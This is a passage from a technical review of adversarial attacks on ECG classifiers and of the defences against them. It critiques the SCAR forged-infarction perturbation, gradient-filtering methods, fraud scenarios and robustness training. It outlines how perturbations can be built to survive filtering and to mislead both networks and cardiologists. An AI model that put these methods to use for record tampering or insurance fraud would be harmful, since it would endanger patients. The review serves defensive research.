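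An overall success rate also doesn't show how high the affected patients' original scores were. Suppose the same attack removes 10% of the flags from each of two models. If one model loses flags only for patients with scores of 5% to 6%, and the other also loses them for patients at 30%, the second failure is far more serious. Studies should therefore group patients by their original score and report, for each group, how many crossed the threshold and how many of those actually had the disease. They should report the same counts for upward shifts, which lead to unnecessary tests.

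Reporting of clean results has already moved some way beyond AUC. According to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, researchers increasingly report calibration (whether a predicted 6% really means 6 in 100) and decision curves. A decision curve shows a model's net benefit at each threshold $t$:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t},$$

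where $n$ is the number of patients. Tsaban and colleagues' published figures imply that about 22% of their test patients died within a year. (Their abstract says 34% of all patients did, but that count seems to include later deaths.) At the threshold of 24%, the net benefit is then about 0.10. An attack that hid a third of the true alarms and left the false ones alone would cut it to about 0.05, so the model would lose half its value at that threshold.

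All of this assumes a threshold, which sometimes doesn't exist. Hernesniemi and colleagues note that doctors have no agreed level of predicted risk at which to implant a defibrillator. They also warn that AUC can make a model look better than it is when the event is rare. Their models' average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are right, averaged over different thresholds, was at most 0.11, compared with 0.047 for guessing. An attack study on a model like theirs would have to report results at several plausible thresholds.

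### Who might want to change a score

In a 2019 policy article in *Science*, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued that US health care gives many people a reason to manipulate algorithms. Insurers use software to approve or reject claims, and regulators have shown interest in letting algorithms measure the results of clinical trials. In an earlier preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues described several scenarios. None involves ECG risk scores, but most have an obvious equivalent for such scores.

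| Who | Scenario for images or records | Possible equivalent for an ECG risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Alters photographs of moles so that the insurer pays for surgery | Raises scores to justify scans or implants |
| Insurer | Alters mildly abnormal eye images so that fewer patients qualify for surgery | Lowers scores that are just above a treatment threshold |
| Drug company | Alters images or wearable readings taken after treatment | Lowers scores after treatment, so that the drug seems to work |
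| Doctor helping a patient | Adds chosen codes or phrases so that software approves a painkiller | Raises the score of a patient who, in the doctor's view, needs treatment |

Trial enrolment creates a similar incentive. If a trial accepts only patients whose predicted risk is above a cutoff, a clinic paid for each participant could raise the scores of patients just below it. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) repeats the concerns about insurance and drug approval.

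Finlayson and colleagues expected fraudsters to choose borderline cases, where even experts can't be certain of the diagnosis. Risk scores suit this strategy particularly well because a borderline score needs the smallest perturbation to cross the threshold, and nobody can tell from the trace that a score of 4% should have been 6%.

### Why not just falsify the record?

One objection is that anyone who can alter an ECG file can probably alter the rest of the record too. Entering a false diagnosis or inflating a bill doesn't require computing gradients. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020*, a review of published research, describes such cases. In one, the record of a visit for a tetanus booster contained a diagnosis of back pain, which the patient denied having. In another, the bill listed a simple visit before a vasectomy as a comprehensive examination,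 although nobody had recorded even the patient's blood pressure.

Finlayson and colleagues answer a version of this objection in their preprint. A fraudster could submit another patient's image, but medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could detect the swap by comparing the image with the patient's earlier ones or by searching for it among previous submissions. A slightly perturbed image of the right patient passes both checks, and a slightly perturbed ECG would probably pass similar ones.

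A fraudster might also perturb a trace, instead of typing in a false score, to get past an audit. Rerunning the model on the stored ECG would expose a typed score, but a perturbed ECG gives the same false score every time. The perturbation is therefore most useful where an insurer or regulator checks the data with its own copy of the model. Where nobody checks, typing in a false score is easier and just as effective.

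Even with checks, a dishonest clinic may have an easier option. It could record several genuine ECGs and submit the one with the most convenient score, without knowing anything about the network. Suppose, as an invented example, that a patient's logit varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of five recordings would on average be about 0.23 below the patient's mean, enough to lower a typical score of 6% to just under 5%.

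### The record of real incidents

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that no sophisticated adversarial attacks were yet known in health care, though less formal manipulation was extremely common. They put the cost of medical fraud at $250 billion. This figure supports their claim that the motive exists, but it also shows that fraudsters were succeeding without adversarial perturbations. A market forecast for all industries, cited in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, predicted that 30% of cyberattacks on AI systems through 2022 would involve adversarial examples, stolen models or poisoned training data.

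The lack of known attacks in 2019 is only weak evidence that none had happened. A perturbed ECG looks ordinary, and a wrong risk score would not stand out, since about half of the patients whom Tsaban and colleagues' model flagged survived the year. To detect tampering, investigators would need something to compare the file with. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that devices compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, when they record the data and store the hash separately.

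## Perturbations that imitate a heart attack

Most attacks on ECG classifiers are designed to leave the correct diagnosis unchanged. In December 2025, Jia and Liao instead described SCAR (Semantic Cardiac Adversarial Representation), a visible change to the trace that is meant to look like a heart attack (myocardial infarction) to both doctors and neural networks. For 82.5% of recordings, it changed the output of the network they used to compute it. But if a cardiologist would also read the altered trace as an infarction, the network has arguably classified it correctly.

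### One waveform for every recording

SCAR is a universal perturbation. The attacker computes a single twelve-lead waveform from the PTB-XL recordings and adds it unchanged to every recording. Jia and Liao set three limits:

- The waveform may reach 0.1 mV in the six limb leads and the chest lead V1, and 0.2 mV in the chest leads V2 to V6.
- Its energy must lie below 15 Hz.
- A smoothing window of 25 samples, or 50 ms, rules out abrupt changes.

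The height limits are 10 to 20 times the 10 µV that earlier attacks allowed. On standard ECG paper, they are 1 or 2 mm.

To choose the limit for V2 to V6, Jia and Liao tried values from 0.02 to 0.6 mV. At 0.2 mV, they report a success rate above 90% and a structural similarity (an image-processing measure that equals 1 for identical signals) above 0.93. Their main results give a success rate of 82.5% at the same limit, and they don't explain the difference. The similarity score also doesn't reliably show whether the diagnosis has changed, because the ST segment takes up only about a seventh of a beat and raising it barely affects a score for the whole trace.

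### Filtering the gradient before each step

Write $v$ for the perturbation and $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to it at step $t$. The update is

$$g'_t = K * F(g_t), \qquad v_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(v_t + \alpha\,\frac{g'_t}{\lVert g'_t\rVert_2}\right).$$

1. Add the current $v$ to some training recordings and compute the gradient $g_t$.
2. Remove the gradient's frequencies above 15 Hz with the filter $F$, then smooth the result over time with the Gaussian kernel $K$.
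3. Scale the smoothed gradient to a length of 1 and move $v$ by a step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Cut back any value that exceeds the limit for its lead.

$v$ is a sum of smooth steps, so it stays smooth except for corners where step 4 cuts it off. The smooth attack of Han and colleagues instead smooths the perturbation before it enters the network. Both attacks compute each new gradient with the current smooth perturbation already in the network's input.

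Filtering only the finished perturbation weakens the attack, just as smoothing after ordinary PGD does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slow wave of size 1 moves a logit by 3, and a fast ripple of the same size moves it by 10. With a total L2 norm of 1, the strongest attack before filtering combines 0.29 of the slow wave with 0.96 of the ripple. The final filter removes the ripple, so the logit moves by only $3 \times 0.29 \approx 0.9$. An attacker who filters each gradient uses only the slow wave, at its full size of 1, and moves the logit by 3.

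In this linear example, enlarging the filtered perturbation to its original size would close the gap. Jia and Liao's formula for their comparison method filters the finished perturbation and cuts off excess height, but does not enlarge what remains. They may therefore have compared SCAR with a smaller perturbation.

In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) had already smoothed image gradients for a different purpose, to make perturbations transfer to other models. They showed that smoothing the gradient is nearly the same as averaging the attack over slightly shifted copies of an image, as long as the network responds to all the copies in much the same way. Their best attack misled eight defended classifiers 82% of the time on average without access to any of them. Smoothing an ECG gradient over 50 ms similarly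 approximates an average over shifts of up to 25 ms. This could help SCAR's perturbations transfer to other models even if the resulting waveform looks nothing like a heart attack.

### A large gain on one network

The comparison method uses DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that moves a recording across a decision boundary. The method combines these changes into one universal perturbation, then filters it with the same frequency and smoothing settings as SCAR. The table gives the fooling rate, which is the share of recordings for which the model's output changes.

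| Network and data | Filtered DeepFool | SCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, PTB-XL (source model) | 80.3% | 82.5% |
| ResNet, PTB-XL | 16.6% | 58.1% |
| Convolution–transformer hybrid, PTB-XL | 34.8% | 31.0% |
| Convolutional network, CPSC2018 | 25.3% | 29.2% |
| Convolutional network, Chapman-Shaoxing | 31.1% | 35.4% |

SCAR's advantage comes almost entirely from the ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers. Over the other four tests, the rates average 44.5% for SCAR and 42.9% for the filtered perturbation. Jia and Liao report no repeated runs, so the small differences could be due to chance. They also don't state whether the rates include recordings that the network misclassified before the perturbation.

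Even the ResNet result doesn't isolate the effect of filtering during the search, because the two methods also search differently. A cleaner comparison would run SCAR's own updates without the filter, apply the filter at the end, and scale the result to the same size.

### Does the waveform really raise the ST segment?

In 90.2% of the successful attacks, the network classified the altered recording as "myocardial infarction". If this percentage and the success rate refer to the same recordings, about 74% of all recordings were misclassified this way. The filtered DeepFool perturbation caused errors that were spread over several classes. Jia and Liao conclude that raising the ST segment is the easiest way to mislead the network within the limits they set, and show an example in which the segment rises.

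The output "infarction" is weak evidence for this explanation, because most infarctions in PTB-XL are not known to be recent. Wagner and colleagues list 186 as early or acute, 1,045 as old and 3,443 as of unknown age. *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, by Mills, Newby and colleagues, states that patients who come to hospital late are more likely to have abnormal Q waves or inverted T waves than a raised ST segment. A network trained on PTB-XL can therefore output "infarction" without responding to ST elevation.

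Timing is another problem. PTB-XL recordings start at arbitrary points in the heartbeat, and Jia and Liao describe no step that aligns the waveform with the beats. A fixed waveform drifts out of step with the heartbeat, a difficulty Ono and colleagues suspected in their hardware test. If the waveform has a bump every 800 ms and the heart beats every 900 ms, a bump that falls on the ST segment in one beat falls 100 ms earlier in the next and largely misses the segment. A cardiologist might see an unsteady baseline instead of an infarction, and the network's output would then be an ordinary error.

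The CPSC2018 dataset has a separate class for ST elevation, so it can be used to test whether the waveform usually raises the ST segment. If it does, most errors on that dataset should fall into this class, but Jia and Liao report only the overall fooling rate for CPSC2018.

### When the correct reading changes too

SCAR's height limits are close to the diagnostic thresholds for ST elevation given in the background section. Mills and colleagues require new elevation in at least two neighbouring leads for an acute infarction.

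| Leads | SCAR's limit | Diagnostic threshold for ST elevation |
|---|---|---|
| Limb leads and V1 | 0.1 mV | 0.1 mV |
| V2 and V3 | 0.2 mV | 0.15 mV for women, 0.2 mV for men aged 40 and over, 0.25 mV for younger men |
| V4 to V6 | 0.2 mV | 0.1 mV |

If the waveform stays at its limit throughout a flat ST segment, the trace meets the threshold in every lead, except in V2 and V3 for men under 40. Because doctors measure the ST segment against the trace's baseline, a waveform that lowers the baseline before the QRS complex and raises the segment after it can produce a shift of up to twice the listed limit.

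Whether such a trace exposes a fault in the model depends on what counts as the correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) compares a model $f$ with a "labeling oracle" $\mathcal{O}$, in practice a group of people who label each input. In the broadest sense, an altered input $x^*$ is adversarial if $f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*)$. The model's output is compared with the correct label of the altered input, which may differ from that of the original. Applying this definition to a normal ECG with SCAR added gives four cases.

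| Cardiologist's reading of the altered trace | Model outputs "infarction" | Model outputs "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The model is wrong, as in an ordinary adversarial attack | The model has resisted the attack |
| Infarction | The model has correctly read a forged trace | The model has missed a visible sign of infarction |

The fooling rate doesn't distinguish between the two cases in the middle column. If most of the altered traces really show ST elevation, the 82.5% measures how well SCAR imitates an infarction, not how often the network makes a mistake.

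Jia and Liao argue that an attack in a hospital must also fool the human reader. They describe the cardiologist as a "Human Firewall" who dismisses jittery perturbations as technical noise. Their argument also applies to smooth, nearly invisible perturbations, because a cardiologist who checks the trace will usually overrule the network. To survive this check, an attack must change what the cardiologist sees.

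An ECG forged to show a heart attack is a real threat, because it could send a healthy person for an urgent and invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The forgery compromises the integrity of the medical record, and a more robust network would not remove this threat. A signature or hash made by the recording device is the better defence.

### The missing reader study

The argument about the human reader also needs evidence that cardiologists accept the forged traces as real. Jia and Liao write that cardiologists found perturbations below 0.2 mV in the chest leads consistent with ST elevation and free of visible artefacts. They don't give the number of cardiologists or traces, or how often the readers diagnosed an infarction. Han and colleagues did report such figures for their two clinicians.

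*CT-GAN* (2019), a study of lung scans, provides a model for a better test. It describes software that adds tumours to CT scans or removes them. Three radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that 60 had been altered. On average, they diagnosed cancer in 99.2% of the scans with added tumours and missed it in 95.8% of those with tumours removed. They correctly found no cancer in any of the ten untouched healthy scans, so ordinary overdiagnosis can't explain the 99.2% figure. After the researchers told them about the attack, they diagnosed a second set of 20 scans, in which the attack succeeded for 70% of added tumours and 90% of removed ones.

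An equivalent ECG study would mix normal traces, real infarctions and SCAR traces, and ask cardiologists to diagnose each one separately. It should show them all twelve leads, because an infarction affects the leads in a characteristic pattern. According to Mills and colleagues, ST elevation from a blocked artery is usually confined to one region of the heart, often with ST depression in the opposite leads. Elevation in nearly all leads suggests other conditions, such as inflammation of the sac around the heart. They also stress that no single criterion confirms an infarction and that the diagnosis also requires a blood test for heart damage.

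The waveform may also be electrically inconsistent. Leads I, II and III measure voltages between the same three electrodes, so lead II always equals lead I plus lead III. If a perturbation raises all three by 0.1 mV, lead II is 0.1 mV too low. None of SCAR's limits prevents this mismatch. A person reading the ECG would probably overlook it, but a program could find it by comparing lead II with the sum of the other two. An attacker who knew of the check could easily adjust the waveform to pass it.

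### Ordinary PGD training already resisted SCAR

Jia and Liao also trained networks on attacked recordings. The undefended network had 4.1% robustness against PGD. Training on PGD examples alone gave 90.2% robustness against SCAR, but training on SCAR examples alone gave only 2.98% robustness against PGD. Training on both gave 90.2% robustness and 71.2% accuracy on unattacked recordings.

They don't define robustness, but it is very unlikely to mean accuracy on all recordings, because 90.2% is well above the clean accuracy. If it means the share of originally correct outputs that stayed correct, the network trained on both attacks classified about 64% of all recordings correctly under SCAR. The share of successful attacks that ended in "infarction" is also given as 90.2%, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

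By these figures, adding SCAR examples to PGD training did not increase resistance to SCAR. Jia and Liao recommend the combination because it had higher clean accuracy than the alternatives.

It is also unclear how much of the resistance came from the training. Jia and Liao don't state whether they computed a new SCAR waveform for each defended network. If they reused the original waveform, they tested only whether it transfers to the defended networks, and it often fails to transfer even without a defence. For example, the undefended convolution–transformer hybrid kept its output on 69% of recordings.

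If a perturbation makes a trace show an infarction, a model that still outputs "normal" may be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this problem with handwritten digits. They tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct output for 87% of test images under any change up to a certain size. They then altered digits within that limit so that people read them differently, such as turning a 3 into a 5. The model agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.

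PGD training could similarly make an ECG network ignore real ST elevation. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many acute infarctions the network detects before and after training. PTB-XL is a poor dataset for this because a test set of one tenth of the recordings would contain only about 19 infarctions labelled early or acute.

Jia and Liao suggest that noisy training data can have a protective effect like that of PGD training. They point out that a SCAR waveform computed on the noisy Chapman-Shaoxing dataset fooled the CPSC2018 network only 8.4% of the time. But this shows that the waveform was weak, not that the network trained on noisy data was robust. Under the PTB-XL waveform, the Chapman-Shaoxing network changed its output more often than the CPSC2018 network, 35.4% against 29.2%. (The same team's separate defence, *CPR* (2025), deals with smooth perturbations computed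 for each recording.)

### Why a filter can't remove the slow frequencies

A filter that removes muscle noise and mains hum would barely change SCAR, because the waveform's energy lies below 15 Hz. Two studies suggest that ECG networks depend heavily on such low frequencies. In *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, a 2026 master's thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington, Tiwari attacked networks that classify heartbeats from MIT-BIH and networks that detect seizures in EEG. The attacks included FGSM, PGD, perturbations confined to particular frequency bands, and a method that learned which frequencies to change.

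Perturbations between 0 and 5 Hz reduced performance the most. Protecting the 5 to 20 Hz band, which contains much of the QRS complex, made the ECG networks significantly more robust. Rare classes were more vulnerable than common ones, so a network's average performance over all recordings can be much better than its performance on an uncommon disorder.

*A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (Bindra and Panwar, 2026) reports a compatible result without an adversarial attack. Low frequencies are usually much stronger than high ones in an ECG. Bindra and Panwar flattened this overall slope in PTB-XL recordings but kept the timing, or phase, of each frequency. The balanced accuracy of three networks that separate normal from abnormal ECGs fell from about 0.86 to between 0.51 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Taking the recordings apart and reassembling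 them with the slope intact had almost no effect.

This intervention changes a recording far more than an adversarial perturbation does. The fitted slope also described the ECGs poorly, because regular heartbeats produce strong peaks at particular frequencies. The experiment therefore shows that the networks need the normal balance of low and high frequencies, but it doesn't show that small changes to the low frequencies would mislead them. Tiwari's attacks are more direct evidence for that.

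A defence that filters out everything below 5 Hz would also remove much of the heartbeat. *Fast time-varying linear filters for suppression of baseline drift in electrocardiographic signals* gives the range of the human heart rate as about 0.67 to 3 Hz. The ST segment depends on even more of the band below 5 Hz. If an infarction raises the segment by a constant amount for 120 ms in each beat, at 75 beats per minute, about 85% of the varying energy of this repeated bump is at 5 Hz or below. The filter would therefore hide most of a real infarction's ST elevation along with the forged one.

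Milder filters can also distort the ST segment. *High-Bandpass Filters in Electrocardiography* reports that filters with a cut-off of 0.5 Hz may do this because they delay some frequencies more than others. In leads with a deep S wave (the downward part of the QRS complex), the distortion can create false ST elevation. According to *Comparison of Motion Artefact Reduction Methods*, the American Heart Association recommended a cut-off of 0.05 Hz in 1990, or up to 0.67 Hz for digital filters that avoid these unequal delays. Even a cut-off of 0.67 Hz removes only drift slower than 40 cycles per minute, so the bump in the example, which repeats 75 times per minute, would pass through.

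Attackers can also design perturbations to survive filtering. *ECGadv* kept its reusable perturbations out of the frequency bands that ECG devices normally remove. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2024) describes a perturbation built mainly from frequencies already present in the data, so a filter can't remove it without damaging the signal.

Filtering may be more useful for a classifier that only has to recognise rhythms than for one that detects infarctions, which requires the frequencies below 5 Hz. A filter that removes those frequencies leaves the R peaks, and their timing is enough to detect many irregular rhythms. The filter would also block the most harmful band in Tiwari's experiments, although an attacker could still use the band from 5 to 20 Hz.

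Jia and Liao mention a version of SCAR with a cut-off of 5 Hz instead of 15 Hz, and describe the perturbed signals as visually indistinguishable from the originals. They give no success rate for this version. If it works, it would avoid the dispute over forged infarctions, because the correct reading would stay the same. A filter still couldn't remove the perturbation without also removing the ST segment.

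## Training ECG classifiers to resist attack

Most researchers working on defence have tried to change the network rather than filter the signal. Between 2020 and 2024, four teams published defences of this kind for ECG classifiers. One penalised sensitivity to small changes, another trained the network on perturbed recordings in two rounds, a third limited how strongly the last layers could respond, and a fourth combined several networks that learn different features.

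The scores for these defences are now mainly of historical interest. They were measured on small networks against a handful of standard attacks, and as of December 2026 only the first defence appears to have been tested against a new attack by another team.

### What a gradient penalty does in one layer

A hypothetical single-layer network multiplies each of four samples, $x = (0.2,\ 1.0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$, by a weight and adds up the products. It classifies the heartbeat as normal if the sum is above 0.5. The table compares two possible sets of weights when an attacker can change each sample by up to 0.1.

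| Weights | Output without attack | Sum of absolute weights | Lowest output under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (2, 1, −2, 2) | 1.0 | 7 | 0.3 |
| B: (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 |

In a single layer, the gradient of the output with respect to a sample is that sample's weight. The attacker can therefore lower the output by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B. Both sets of weights classify the clean heartbeat correctly, so an ordinary loss does not favour either. A loss that also penalises the gradient favours B.

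A penalty on the gradient alone has a loophole. Halving every weight in this layer halves the gradient, but it also halves the output. In a network that picks the class with the highest logit, the winner stays the same and so does the smallest perturbation that changes it. Ma and Liang (2020), in *Improve Robustness of DNN for ECG Signal Classification*, closed this loophole by penalising a ratio:

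$$R = \frac{\varepsilon\,\lVert w_y\rVert_1}{|z_y|}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $w_y$ is its gradient with respect to the input, and $\lVert w_y\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The numerator is the most that a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can move the logit, and the denominator is the logit, so they called $R$ a bound on the noise-to-signal ratio (NSR). In the example, $R$ is 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B, and halving the weights does not change either value.

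The same formula works approximately for a deep network. The common ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network built from these units is exactly linear in a small region around each recording. A larger perturbation switches some units on or off, which changes the gradient, and $R$ no longer limits the output. $R$ also covers only the correct class, so penalizing it doesn't directly prevent an attack that succeeds by raising the logit of a wrong class.

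### Noise-to-signal-ratio and Jacobian regularisation

The full study followed a year later. Ma and Liang (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained their networks with the loss

$$L = (z_y-1)^2 + \sum_{i\neq y} z_i^2 + \sum_{i\neq y}\max(0,\,1-z_y+z_i) + \beta\log(1+R).$$

The first two terms pull the correct logit towards 1 and the other logits towards 0. The third penalises any wrong class whose logit comes within 1 of the correct one. $\beta$ sets the weight of the NSR penalty. When the network misclassifies a training recording, only the first term applies, because stabilising a wrong answer would not help.

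They compared this with Jacobian regularisation, an older method from image classification, which adds a penalty on all the gradients to the ordinary loss $L_{\text{CE}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\sqrt{\sum_{d,k}\Big(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_d}\Big)^2}.$$

The sum runs over every sample $d$, every class $k$ and every recording in a training batch, so it includes the wrong classes. But squaring the gradients fits an L-infinity budget less well than adding their absolute values, as the NSR penalty does. For example, the gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same sum of squares, but an attacker who can change every sample moves the output twice as far with the second. The NSR penalty is also twice as high for the second.

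The tests used PGD with 100 steps. Each MIT-BIH input was a single heartbeat of 187 numbers with a maximum of 1, so a perturbation of 0.01 is about 10 µV if the peak is 1 mV. Each CPSC2018 input was a whole recording with each lead scaled to between −1 and 1, and the test set had 450 recordings. The table gives the accuracy of the convolutional networks in percent.

| Training | MIT-BIH, clean | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.1 | CPSC2018, clean | PGD, 0.01 | SAP, 0.01 |
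|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 76.3 | 0.0 | 79.6 | 0.4 | 55.3 |
| Adversarial | 91.2 | 90.0 | 64.7 | 82.7 | 63.6 | 70.2 |
| Jacobian | 88.5 | 86.2 | 50.1 | 82.2 | 67.3 | 81.3 |
| NSR | 93.3 | 90.6 | 72.4 | 83.3 | 67.3 | 82.2 |

On single heartbeats, NSR gave the best protection and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. On CPSC2018, it tied with Jacobian regularisation under PGD, and its four-point lead over adversarial training could be due to chance in a test of this size.

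The choice of $\beta$ for CPSC2018 also looks fragile. Ma and Liang picked 1.0 using a validation set of just 45 recordings, on which values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 gave clean accuracies of 73%, 93% and 67%. The models trained with 0.9 and 1.1 therefore misclassified 9 and 12 more recordings than the model trained with 1.0. These jumps suggest that training was unstable, and a second run with the same $\beta$ might have given a worse result.

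Ma and Liang's method, NSR, was no faster than adversarial training on CPSC2018, although they criticise adversarial training for needing so much computation. Training a network took 12 hours with either method, compared with about 2 hours for an ordinary network and 24 for a Jacobian one. Ma and Liang limited adversarial training to 20 attack steps because 100 would have taken 60 hours per network.

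### When a weaker attack does more damage

SAP is usually a weaker attack than PGD, as the linear account predicts, but Ma and Liang found that it was stronger against some of the adversarially trained networks. They also tested a simpler network without convolutions on MIT-BIH. After adversarial training, its accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.1 was 57% under PGD and 24% under SAP.

Every SAP perturbation also fits within the PGD budget, so a thorough PGD search would have lowered the score at least as much. PGD must have missed perturbations that SAP found, and its score overstated this network's robustness by at least 33 points. A common cause of such misses is training that hides the gradients an attack needs without removing the weakness.

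The NSR networks always did better under SAP than under PGD, but the 2020 paper contains a similar warning about them. Ma and Liang ran SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, on 162 heartbeats of each class. At a budget of 0.1, it reduced the simpler NSR network's accuracy to about 51%, whereas 100-step PGD on the full test set left it at 61%. PGD has full access to the network, so it should have reduced accuracy more than SPSA did. The number of steps also mattered, as the same network scored 69% under 20-step PGD.

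### Distillation with perturbed recordings

Shao, Fu and colleagues described another approach in *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*. Distillation trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network produced. A recording of AF normally has the label "100% AF". The first network might instead output 80% AF, 15% other rhythm and 5% normal, which also shows which other classes the recording resembles.

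1. Train the first network on clean recordings and on SAP versions of them, with equal weight.
2. Run it on the training recordings and keep its probabilities $q_i$ as the new labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design from scratch on these labels, again with clean recordings $x$ and SAP versions $x'$.
4. Use only the second network.

With $p_i$ for the second network's probabilities, its loss is

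$$L = -\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log p_i(x) \;-\; \tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log p_i(x').$$

Defensive distillation, an earlier method, does not train on perturbed recordings. It divides the logits by a "temperature" during training, which makes the gradients smaller. Shao and colleagues got their best results with a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged.

They used the PhysioNet 2017 dataset, the 13-layer network that Han and colleagues had attacked, and the same budget of 10. They trained each network five times. Judging by the drops they report, clean accuracy was 86% to 87% for every method. The table gives the average accuracy under SAP.

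| Defence | Perturbations computed on an undefended network | Perturbations computed on the defended network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 76.8% | 42.2% |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| NSR regularisation | 83.6% | 73.4% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 80.4% |
| Adversarial distillation training | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The middle column shows only how well old perturbations transfer to a new network. An attacker with the defended network's weights would compute new perturbations, as in the last column, and Jacobian regularisation gave no protection against those.

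This is the only independent retest of Ma and Liang's methods, and it may understate their performance. Shao and colleagues reused the penalty weights from the CPSC2018 experiments, where the signals ranged from −1 to 1. In the retest, a perturbation of 10 was small, so the signal values were much larger and the gradient per unit much smaller. The same weight $\lambda$ would then have penalised the gradient far less. Jacobian regularisation might do better with a weight chosen for this dataset.

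Most of the protection came from adversarial training, which almost doubled the accuracy under attack. Distillation added another 2.3 points, well beyond the variation of about half a point between runs. But the distilled version was trained for two rounds of 100 passes through the data, compared with one round for ordinary adversarial training. A fair comparison would give both the same amount of training.

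The accuracy figures also understate the loss in the rare classes. When the defended network was attacked, its accuracy fell by 4.4% of its clean value, but its F1 score, which weights all four classes equally, fell by 11.6%. AF and noise are the two rarest classes, so the defense may have protected patients with AF less than the 82.7% suggests.

People still test defences with perturbations computed for the undefended network. MathWorks' *Improve Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Network for ECG Signal Classification*, a tutorial for the 2026 release of MATLAB, retrains an AF detector on FGSM examples, raising its accuracy on those examples from 0% to 92%. But the tutorial computed the examples for the original network and reused them for testing, so the 92% doesn't show how the retrained network would perform against a new attack.

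### CASLCNet: limiting the last layers

In the one-layer example, the weights determined how far an attack could move the output. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification*, built a network called CASLCNet whose last layers have a fixed limit instead. Each unit in these layers measures a distance:

$$u(x) = \max_i |x_i - w_i| + b.$$

If no input changes by more than 0.1, the largest distance can't change by more than 0.1 either, whatever the weights and however many inputs there are. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz. Stacking the layers preserves this property, so if the winning class leads by 0.4, changing each input by less than 0.2 can't change the result.

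This guarantee covers only changes to the 512 features that enter the distance layers. An ordinary convolutional network computes those features from the ECG, with no such limit on how much they can change when the ECG does. If a 0.01 change to the ECG moves some of the features by 0.5, the guarantee is useless. CASLCNet therefore has no certified robustness to changes in the ECG itself.

Two further measures are meant to keep the features stable. One reduces the influence of filters that matter little for the predicted class, because perturbed recordings often activate these filters strongly. The correct label determines which filters matter during training, but in use the network has to rely on its own provisional prediction, which an attack might also change.

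The other is a form of adversarial training called MART. For a clean recording $x$ and its perturbed version $x'$, the loss is

$$L = \text{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big).$$

BCE, a strengthened version of the usual loss, penalises wrong answers on the perturbed recording. KL measures how far the perturbation shifted the predicted probabilities. The last factor gives this shift more weight when the network assigned a low probability to the correct class $y$ on the unperturbed recording.

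On MIT-BIH heartbeats, CASLCNet's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 85.3% under PGD at 0.1. The CPSC2018 results are more surprising.

| Attack on CASLCNet, CPSC2018 | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.9% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 86.7% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0.01 | 84.9% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0.1 | 74.7% |
| MI-FGSM, 100 steps | 0.01 | 61.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | not stated | 60.9% |

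MI-FGSM, which accumulates gradients as the attack on face videos does, did far more damage with a budget of 0.01 than PGD did with a budget of 0.1. A network's robustness depends on its accuracy under the strongest attack, so CASLCNet's robust accuracy at 0.01 is at most 61%, below the 67% that NSR kept under PGD on a test set of the same size.

In the FGSM row, the attack makes the network more accurate, which should not happen and is another reason for caution. The distance units may be the cause, because the gradient of a maximum is zero for every input except the one with the largest distance, and so gives PGD little information about the others.

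The training method may also have contributed. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied a related method that also penalises shifts in the probabilities. It sometimes produced image classifiers that did much better under PGD than under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. This happened more often with small training batches and many classes. The CPSC2018 version of CASLCNet had smaller batches than the MIT-BIH version (64 against 512) and more classes (nine against five), but it also had a lower learning rate, which should reduce the risk. On CPSC2018, CASLCNet's overall robustness score under PGD was 83% with MART and 52% with standard adversarial training. On MIT-BIH, the two methods scored the same.

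### A thirty-point lead that depends on the range

The overall score comes from Ma and Liang. It combines clean accuracy with the average accuracy over all perturbation sizes up to some maximum:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{clean accuracy}\times\text{average accuracy under attack}}.$$

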